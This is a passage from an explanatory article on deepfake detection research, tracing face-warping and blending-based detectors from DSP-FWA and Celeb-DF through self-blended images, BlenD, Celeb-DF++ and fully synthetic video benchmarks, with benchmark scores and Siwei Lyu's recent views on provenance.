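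### DSP-FWA

In November 2019 the group released DSP-FWA, a refined version of the detector. In its code repository, *DSP FWA*, Li and Lyu describe a "dual spatial pyramid" that works on both the image and the features the network extracts from it. It is meant to handle faces of different sizes.

The repository gives little detail on spatial pyramid pooling, an established technique that He, Zhang and colleagues (2014) introduced to neural networks in *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition*. The filters of a convolutional network can scan a picture of any size, and a bigger picture produces a bigger map of responses. The final layers, however, need a fixed number of inputs, so designers usually crop or resize every picture first. Pyramid pooling instead divides the map into a fixed number of regions and keeps each filter's strongest response in each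 region. Grids of 3 by 3, 2 by 2 and 1 by 1 make 14 regions, so 256 filters give 14 × 256 = 3,584 numbers for a picture of any size.

The fine grid keeps the approximate location of each response, and the coarse one summarises the whole face. This suits a detector that has to find slight blur on one face and heavy blur on another.

In Li and colleagues' comparison, DSP-FWA scored 97.7% by frame on UADFV, barely above FWA's 97.4%. On the high-quality half of DeepfakeTIMIT, it scored 99.7%, against 93.2% for FWA. Those 128-pixel fakes evidently still contained enough traces for a better network to detect, so FWA's drop in score there was not simply due to missing traces.

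*Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021), a study of deepfakes collected from video-sharing sites, describes both versions as trained on the same data, which suggests that the gain came from the design. But the repository cites only the original face-warping paper, which has no experiments on the pyramid, so it's unclear how much the image-level and feature-level parts each contributed.

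## How well did the detectors work on other deepfakes, and what survives of them?

In November 2019, a year after the two papers, Lyu's group released a dataset of more convincing face swaps and tested both detectors on it. Neither did well. The head-pose detector has had few successors. Researchers still train detectors on simulated fakes, as Li and Lyu did, but they now simulate different flaws.

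### Celeb-DF

Li and colleagues built Celeb-DF because the fakes in research datasets looked much worse than the ones circulating online. Many of the research fakes had blurry faces, visible seams or mismatched skin colours, and some showed the original face beside the new one. A detector that catches fakes like these may still miss one good enough to fool people.

The dataset contains 590 real clips of 59 celebrities, mostly from YouTube interviews, and 5,639 fakes that the group made by swapping the celebrities' faces. Because the fakes use many different faces, a detector can't succeed by recognising just one, as it could with Nicolas Cage's in UADFV.

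The group improved four parts of the 2018 pipeline. Larger networks generated faces of 256 by 256 pixels instead of 64 or 128. The group randomly shifted the colours of the training pictures so that the network had to reproduce whatever colouring it received, then matched each synthetic face's skin colour to the target's. The software also generated more of the area around the features and trimmed it with a soft-edged mask that reached over the cheeks and below the lower lip. A Kalman filter, which smooths noisy measurements, reduced flicker by steadying the landmarks from frame to frame.

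The larger faces directly weaken the face-warping detector's cue, but none of the four changes addresses the landmark mismatch behind the head-pose detector.

Li and colleagues ran 13 detectors as published, without retraining, and scored them on single frames. The table shows four of the detectors. Xception-c23 is a general-purpose image classifier that another team had trained on FaceForensics++ videos at medium compression.

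| Test set (AUC by frame) | Head-pose | FWA | DSP-FWA | Xception-c23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADFV | 89.0% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 91.2% |
| DeepfakeTIMIT, low quality | 55.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 95.9% |
| DeepfakeTIMIT, high quality | 53.2% | 93.2% | 99.7% | 94.4% |
| FaceForensics++, deepfakes only | 47.3% | 80.1% | 93.0% | 99.7% |
| Google's dataset | 56.1% | 74.3% | 81.1% | 85.9% |
| DeepFake Detection Challenge | 55.9% | 72.7% | 75.5% | 72.2% |
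| Celeb-DF | 54.6% | 56.9% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| Average | 58.7% | 82.1% | 87.4% | 86.4% |

The head-pose detector performed close to chance on every dataset except UADFV, the source of its training videos. Better synthesis can't be the whole reason, because the low-quality half of DeepfakeTIMIT has 64-pixel faces, like UADFV, and the detector scored only 55.1% on it. This fits Lutz and Bassett's later finding that the detector had learned peculiarities of UADFV.

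DSP-FWA had the highest average of all 13 detectors, although it was trained without any deepfakes. The average slightly overstates its performance because DeepfakeTIMIT counts twice. On the three newest datasets (the last three in the table), DSP-FWA averaged 73.7% and Xception-c23 averaged 74.5%.

Every detector did poorly on Celeb-DF, with scores from 48.2% to 65.5%, so the difficulty wasn't specific to detectors that look for warping. Because the group changed the face size, colours, masks and landmarks together, the test can't show how much of FWA's drop to 56.9% came from the larger faces.

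### Compression

Websites often recompress uploaded videos, so Li and colleagues repeated the Celeb-DF test on H.264 videos at medium and heavy compression. DSP-FWA's score fell from 64.6% to 57.7% and then to 47.2%, which is no better than guessing. FWA started closer to chance and fell less, from 56.9% to 52.2%. Both detectors depend on fine detail, which compression removes, and this would explain the drops.

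Li and colleagues write that compression did not significantly affect Xception, which was trained on compressed video, but their figures support this only for medium compression. Under heavy compression, Xception-c23's score fell from 65.3% to 52.5%, and the score of a version trained on heavily compressed video fell from 65.5% to 59.4%.

### DeepfakeBench

The Celeb-DF test compared detectors that differed in both network and training data, so it couldn't separate their effects. For DeepfakeBench, Yan and colleagues retrained 15 detectors on FaceForensics++ and tested them, frame by frame, on eight other datasets. FWA averaged 72.4%, compared with 77.2% for a plain Xception classifier. Yan and colleagues left out the head-pose detector because of its "limited scalability to large-scale datasets".

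The FWA in this comparison is a reimplementation that uses Xception instead of ResNet50, omits DSP-FWA's spatial pyramid, and is trained on simulated fakes made from FaceForensics++ images. Yan and colleagues wanted the detectors to use the same network where possible, so that any difference in score would come from the method.

Plain Xception used the same network as the reconstruction but learned from actual fakes instead of simulated ones, and its average score was about five points higher. The reconstruction is a poor guide to the original detector, though, since it scored 85.4% on UADFV and the original scored 97.4%.

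The results behind the average also varied widely between datasets. FWA beat Xception by ten points on DeeperForensics-1.0, a large collection of face swaps, but lost by more than nine on the DeepFake Detection Challenge. All the scores are probably a little high, because Yan and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on the test set.

### Face X-ray and the blending cue

Face-swap software could remove the resolution cue by generating larger faces, but it still had to paste each face into a frame. Lingzhi Li, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection*, proposed looking for the seam where the face meets the frame. A camera's sensor, lens and compression leave faint patterns in every photograph, and these tend to be consistent across the picture. A synthetic face has different patterns, so the patterns change at the seam.

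The software combines the two pictures by a weighted average at each pixel:

result = M × face + (1 − M) × background

The mask M is 1 inside the pasted face, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 at the soft edge. The detector has to draw a second picture, the "face X-ray", whose brightness at each pixel is 4M(1 − M). This is 0 (black) where M is 0 or 1, 0.36 where M is 0.9, and 1 (white) where M is 0.5. A fake should therefore produce a picture with a bright outline around the pasted area, and a real photograph should produce an all-black one.

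To make training examples, the program finds two real faces with similar landmarks, matches their average colours and blends one into the other. Because the program sets the mask, the correct outline is already known. Like FWA, which Lingzhi Li and colleagues cite as related work, this method needs no deepfakes for training.

Larger synthetic faces weaken the resolution cue because they need less enlarging. The blending cue can remain even when a face needs no enlarging, since the face still comes from a different source than the skin around it. Only a method that avoids pasting, or hides the join very well, removes the blending cue.

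The reconstructed FWA in DeepfakeBench scored 90.0% on videos made with Face2Face, which changes a person's expression instead of swapping the face. That is only two points less than it scored on FaceForensics++ deepfakes, so Lingzhi Li and colleagues seem to go too far when they also claim that FWA isn't applicable to other manipulations such as Face2Face.

Face X-ray didn't clearly beat FWA in that benchmark either. It averaged 69.9% on the eight unseen datasets, against FWA's 72.4%, but FWA led only because of DeeperForensics-1.0, where Face X-ray scored 55.3%. On the other seven datasets, Face X-ray averaged 71.9% and FWA 69.4%. Yan and colleagues had to reconstruct Face X-ray too, because its code wasn't public.

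### Self-blended images

Blending two people's faces can produce odd results that are too easy to spot. Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, avoided this by blending a photograph with an altered copy of itself:

1. The program makes two copies of the photograph and picks one at random.
2. It shifts that copy's colours, brightness and contrast, and either reduces its resolution or sharpens it.
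3. It slightly resizes and moves the copy that will supply the face.
4. It draws a mask around the face from the landmarks, then distorts and softens it.
5. It blends the two copies, using the pasted face at full strength half the time and at 25%, 50% or 75% otherwise.

Shiohara and Yamasaki's method is closer to FWA than Face X-ray is, because it makes each fake from a single photograph. It also reproduces both of the 2018 flaws. Reducing the resolution of one copy of the photograph recreates the mismatch that FWA looks for, and moving the face puts the features slightly out of place, as in the head-pose paper. Shiohara and Yamasaki add mismatched colours and a visible join. They say that FWA fails on recent benchmarks because deepfakes have improved, so they make their simulated fakes more varied and harder to recognise.

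Their detector, which learned only from real FaceForensics++ videos and self-blended copies of them, scored 93.2% by video on Celeb-DF. They list DSP-FWA at 69.3%, a figure they took from earlier work. The self-blended copies can't account for the whole 24-point gap, because the two detectors also used different networks and different photographs.

Self-blended images, like FWA's simulated fakes, also have the advantage that each one has a matching real photograph. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, found that such pairing also matters when the training fakes are actual deepfakes. Their detector, GenD, adapts a large pre-trained image network by changing only 0.03% of its parameters. It worked best on unfamiliar datasets when the training set paired each fake with the real video it was made from.

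### What do recent detectors respond to?

In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (May 2026), the GenD researchers Yermakov, Cech and colleagues propose an explanation for why recent detectors work on datasets they weren't trained on. (Alpha is the usual name for the weight M in the formula above.) They argue that most single-frame detectors succeed mainly by finding traces of blending, and mostly ignore implausible anatomy and the traces that a particular generator leaves.

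Their first test replaced the fakes in nine datasets with self-blended images, which contain nothing generated by a neural network. The four detectors tested were trained on FaceForensics++ and had not been trained on such images. GenD distinguished the self-blended images from real ones with an AUC of 97.6%, and the least sensitive detector, FS-VFM, reached 90.6%.

In the second test, Yermakov and colleagues tried to make a detector ignore blending. They trained the same network three times on 720 real and 2,880 fake FaceForensics++ videos and measured its average AUC over 15 datasets. The average was 89.3% with no additional training examples, 91.1% when they added 720 self-blended examples labelled as fake, and 82.8% when they labelled the same kind of examples as real.

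The fall shows that the detector had been relying on something that self-blended images share with deepfakes. Yermakov and colleagues treat these images as containing only blending artifacts, which is too narrow. The images also contain mismatched colours and sharpness, so the detector may have been relying on more than the join. An 82.8% average is also consistent with the detector relying substantially on other cues.

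A third experiment separates the join from the mismatch more cleanly. The researchers brightened the face in real Celeb-DF videos and pasted it back. A 10% change in brightness was enough for GenD to score above 96% when the edge was sharp, but it took a change of about 60% when the edge was blurred. They also brightened whole real frames to rule out brightness itself as the clue. GenD evidently responds strongly to the edge, which is a practical problem because just lightening a face in an ordinary video editor could set it off.

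### BlenD

Yermakov and colleagues built BlenD, a detector that deliberately exploits blending. They took 25,000 real face images from 50 varied sources, made a self-blended fake from each, and trained a large pre-trained network on both sets. BlenD averaged 91.3% by video over 15 datasets released between 2019 and 2025, slightly ahead of GenD at 90.4%, which was trained on actual deepfakes. The detector based on Shiohara and Yamasaki's original method averaged 81.2% in the same test, so a large part of BlenD's success comes from its newer network and more varied photographs.

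The researchers did use deepfakes to choose the final version of BlenD. They based the choice on performance on a separate collection that included 4,474 fake videos from the training and validation portions of four of the test datasets. None of the videos was in the final test.

They also compared simulated fakes with actual ones by training the same network on each of five datasets, using either the dataset's own fakes or self-blended ones. Self-blended fakes gave better results on unfamiliar data in four cases. When the network was trained on DeepSpeak v2, a 2025 dataset, they raised the average from 67.6% to 90.0%. The exception was FaceForensics++, where the dataset's own fakes gave 88.8% and self-blended ones 87.6%. DeepfakeBench had found a bigger advantage for actual fakes in 2023, but it used FWA's simpler simulations and trained only on FaceForensics++.

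BlenD is weak on videos made without pasting a face into the frame. It scored 55.0% on LivePortrait, a program that animates a still portrait and, according to Yermakov and colleagues, has no explicit paste-back step. But it scored 98.0% on Diff2Lip, which generates a face with a modern diffusion model and then pastes it into the frame. So the blending cue can still work against an advanced generator if the generated face is pasted in.

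However, the absence of pasting is only part of the explanation. BlenD scored 71.5% on entirely generated faces in another dataset, higher than all five detectors compared with it. Averaging its outputs with those of FS-VFM, which reacts less to blending, also raised the 15-dataset average to 94.0%.

### Celeb-DF++

Pasting is now only one of several ways to make a deepfake. In 2025, Li and colleagues, again including Lyu, extended their dataset and named the new version *Celeb-DF++*. It has the same 590 real videos but 53,196 fakes made with 22 methods. Eight of the methods swap faces, seven make one person's face follow another's movements (reenactment), and seven animate a face to match recorded speech.

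They tested 24 detectors, but not the head-pose detector or FWA. After training on FaceForensics++, the detectors averaged 80.9% by video on Celeb-DF and 73.8% on Celeb-DF++. The self-blended detector scored 79.4% on Celeb-DF and 73.4% on Celeb-DF++. Shiohara and Yamasaki had reported 93.2% for it on Celeb-DF, and Yermakov and colleagues measured 86.2%, so such scores depend a lot on who runs the test.

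Detectors' scores on individual deepfake methods often differed widely from their averages. When trained on Celeb-DF, Effort, the best detector overall, scored 99.0% on one kind of face swap but 48.8% on SadTalker, which animates a face from speech. In Yermakov and colleagues' results, BlenD scored 91.8% on the dataset's face swaps but 66.2% on its reenactments.

Compression hurt detectors trained on Celeb-DF less than it had hurt DSP-FWA. When Li and colleagues compressed the videos fairly heavily, the average for eight of these detectors fell only from 72.1% to 69.9%, though the compression was somewhat milder than the heavy setting used in 2019.

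An image network that was never trained to detect deepfakes can still score well on this dataset. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) left such a network unchanged and fitted a simple linear classifier to its output. Using the network's best layer, the classifier scored 79.7% by frame on Celeb-DF++, close to Effort's 83.0% and above seven other specialised detectors. It scored only 48.3% on a layer slightly further in. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a high benchmark score reflects the cue a detector's designer had in mind.

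### Fully synthetic video

Fully synthetic video gives no reason to expect either of the 2018 cues, because the generator produces the whole frame, including the background, instead of pasting a face into real footage. It doesn't have to warp the face to fit, and the frame contains no real jaw or skin to compare the face with.

In September 2026, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues tested detectors on this kind of video in *DF26*. They collected 271 real five-second clips of people speaking in public and generated 2,420 matching fakes with seven recent programs, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. They ran nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++. The best, a version of GenD, scored 69.7%, down from 89.9% on Celeb-DF++. A detector that follows the face over time fell from 94.3% to 49.8%.

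People also did badly on DF26. In 232 sessions, student volunteers recognised 52.6% of its fakes, compared with 74.5% of those in Celeb-DF++. They judged the real videos about equally well in both datasets.

The fakes still contain detectable traces, however. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD on videos from one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on other kinds of scene. Its average over all the generators rose from 76.0% to 82.3%, and its score on Veo 3.1 rose from 76.6% to 95.6%. But the results depended heavily on the training generator. Training on videos from Wan 2.2 left the average almost unchanged, and training on videos from LTX 2.3 lowered it to 72.3%. Nobody has yet found a flaw in fully synthetic video that is as common and as easy to simulate as the edge of a pasted face.

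### Lyu's view in 2025 and 2026

Lyu, now at the University at Buffalo, has become more doubtful that visual flaws can reveal deepfakes. In the essay *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025), which Fortune ran that December, he wrote that new video models produce stable faces without the "flicker, warping or structural distortions" that were once reliable evidence. The university's January reprint, *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (2026), ends by saying that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate."

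Lyu seems to use "warping" to mean distortion that a viewer can see, rather than the faint loss of detail that FWA measured. He mainly argues that people can no longer rely on their own judgement, and he expects protection to come from infrastructure instead. Part of that infrastructure is provenance, a record of where a file came from. He recommends cryptographically signed media and AI tools that follow the specifications of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry standards group. A valid signature can show that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but most genuine footage has no signature, so the lack of one doesn't show that a video is fake.

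Some form of detection is still necessary for unsigned video. Lyu also recommends forensic tools that examine more than one kind of evidence, such as pictures and sound, and cites his own lab's Deepfake-o-Meter as an example. That part of his advice has changed little since 2019, when he told Congress that no single technique would be enough.
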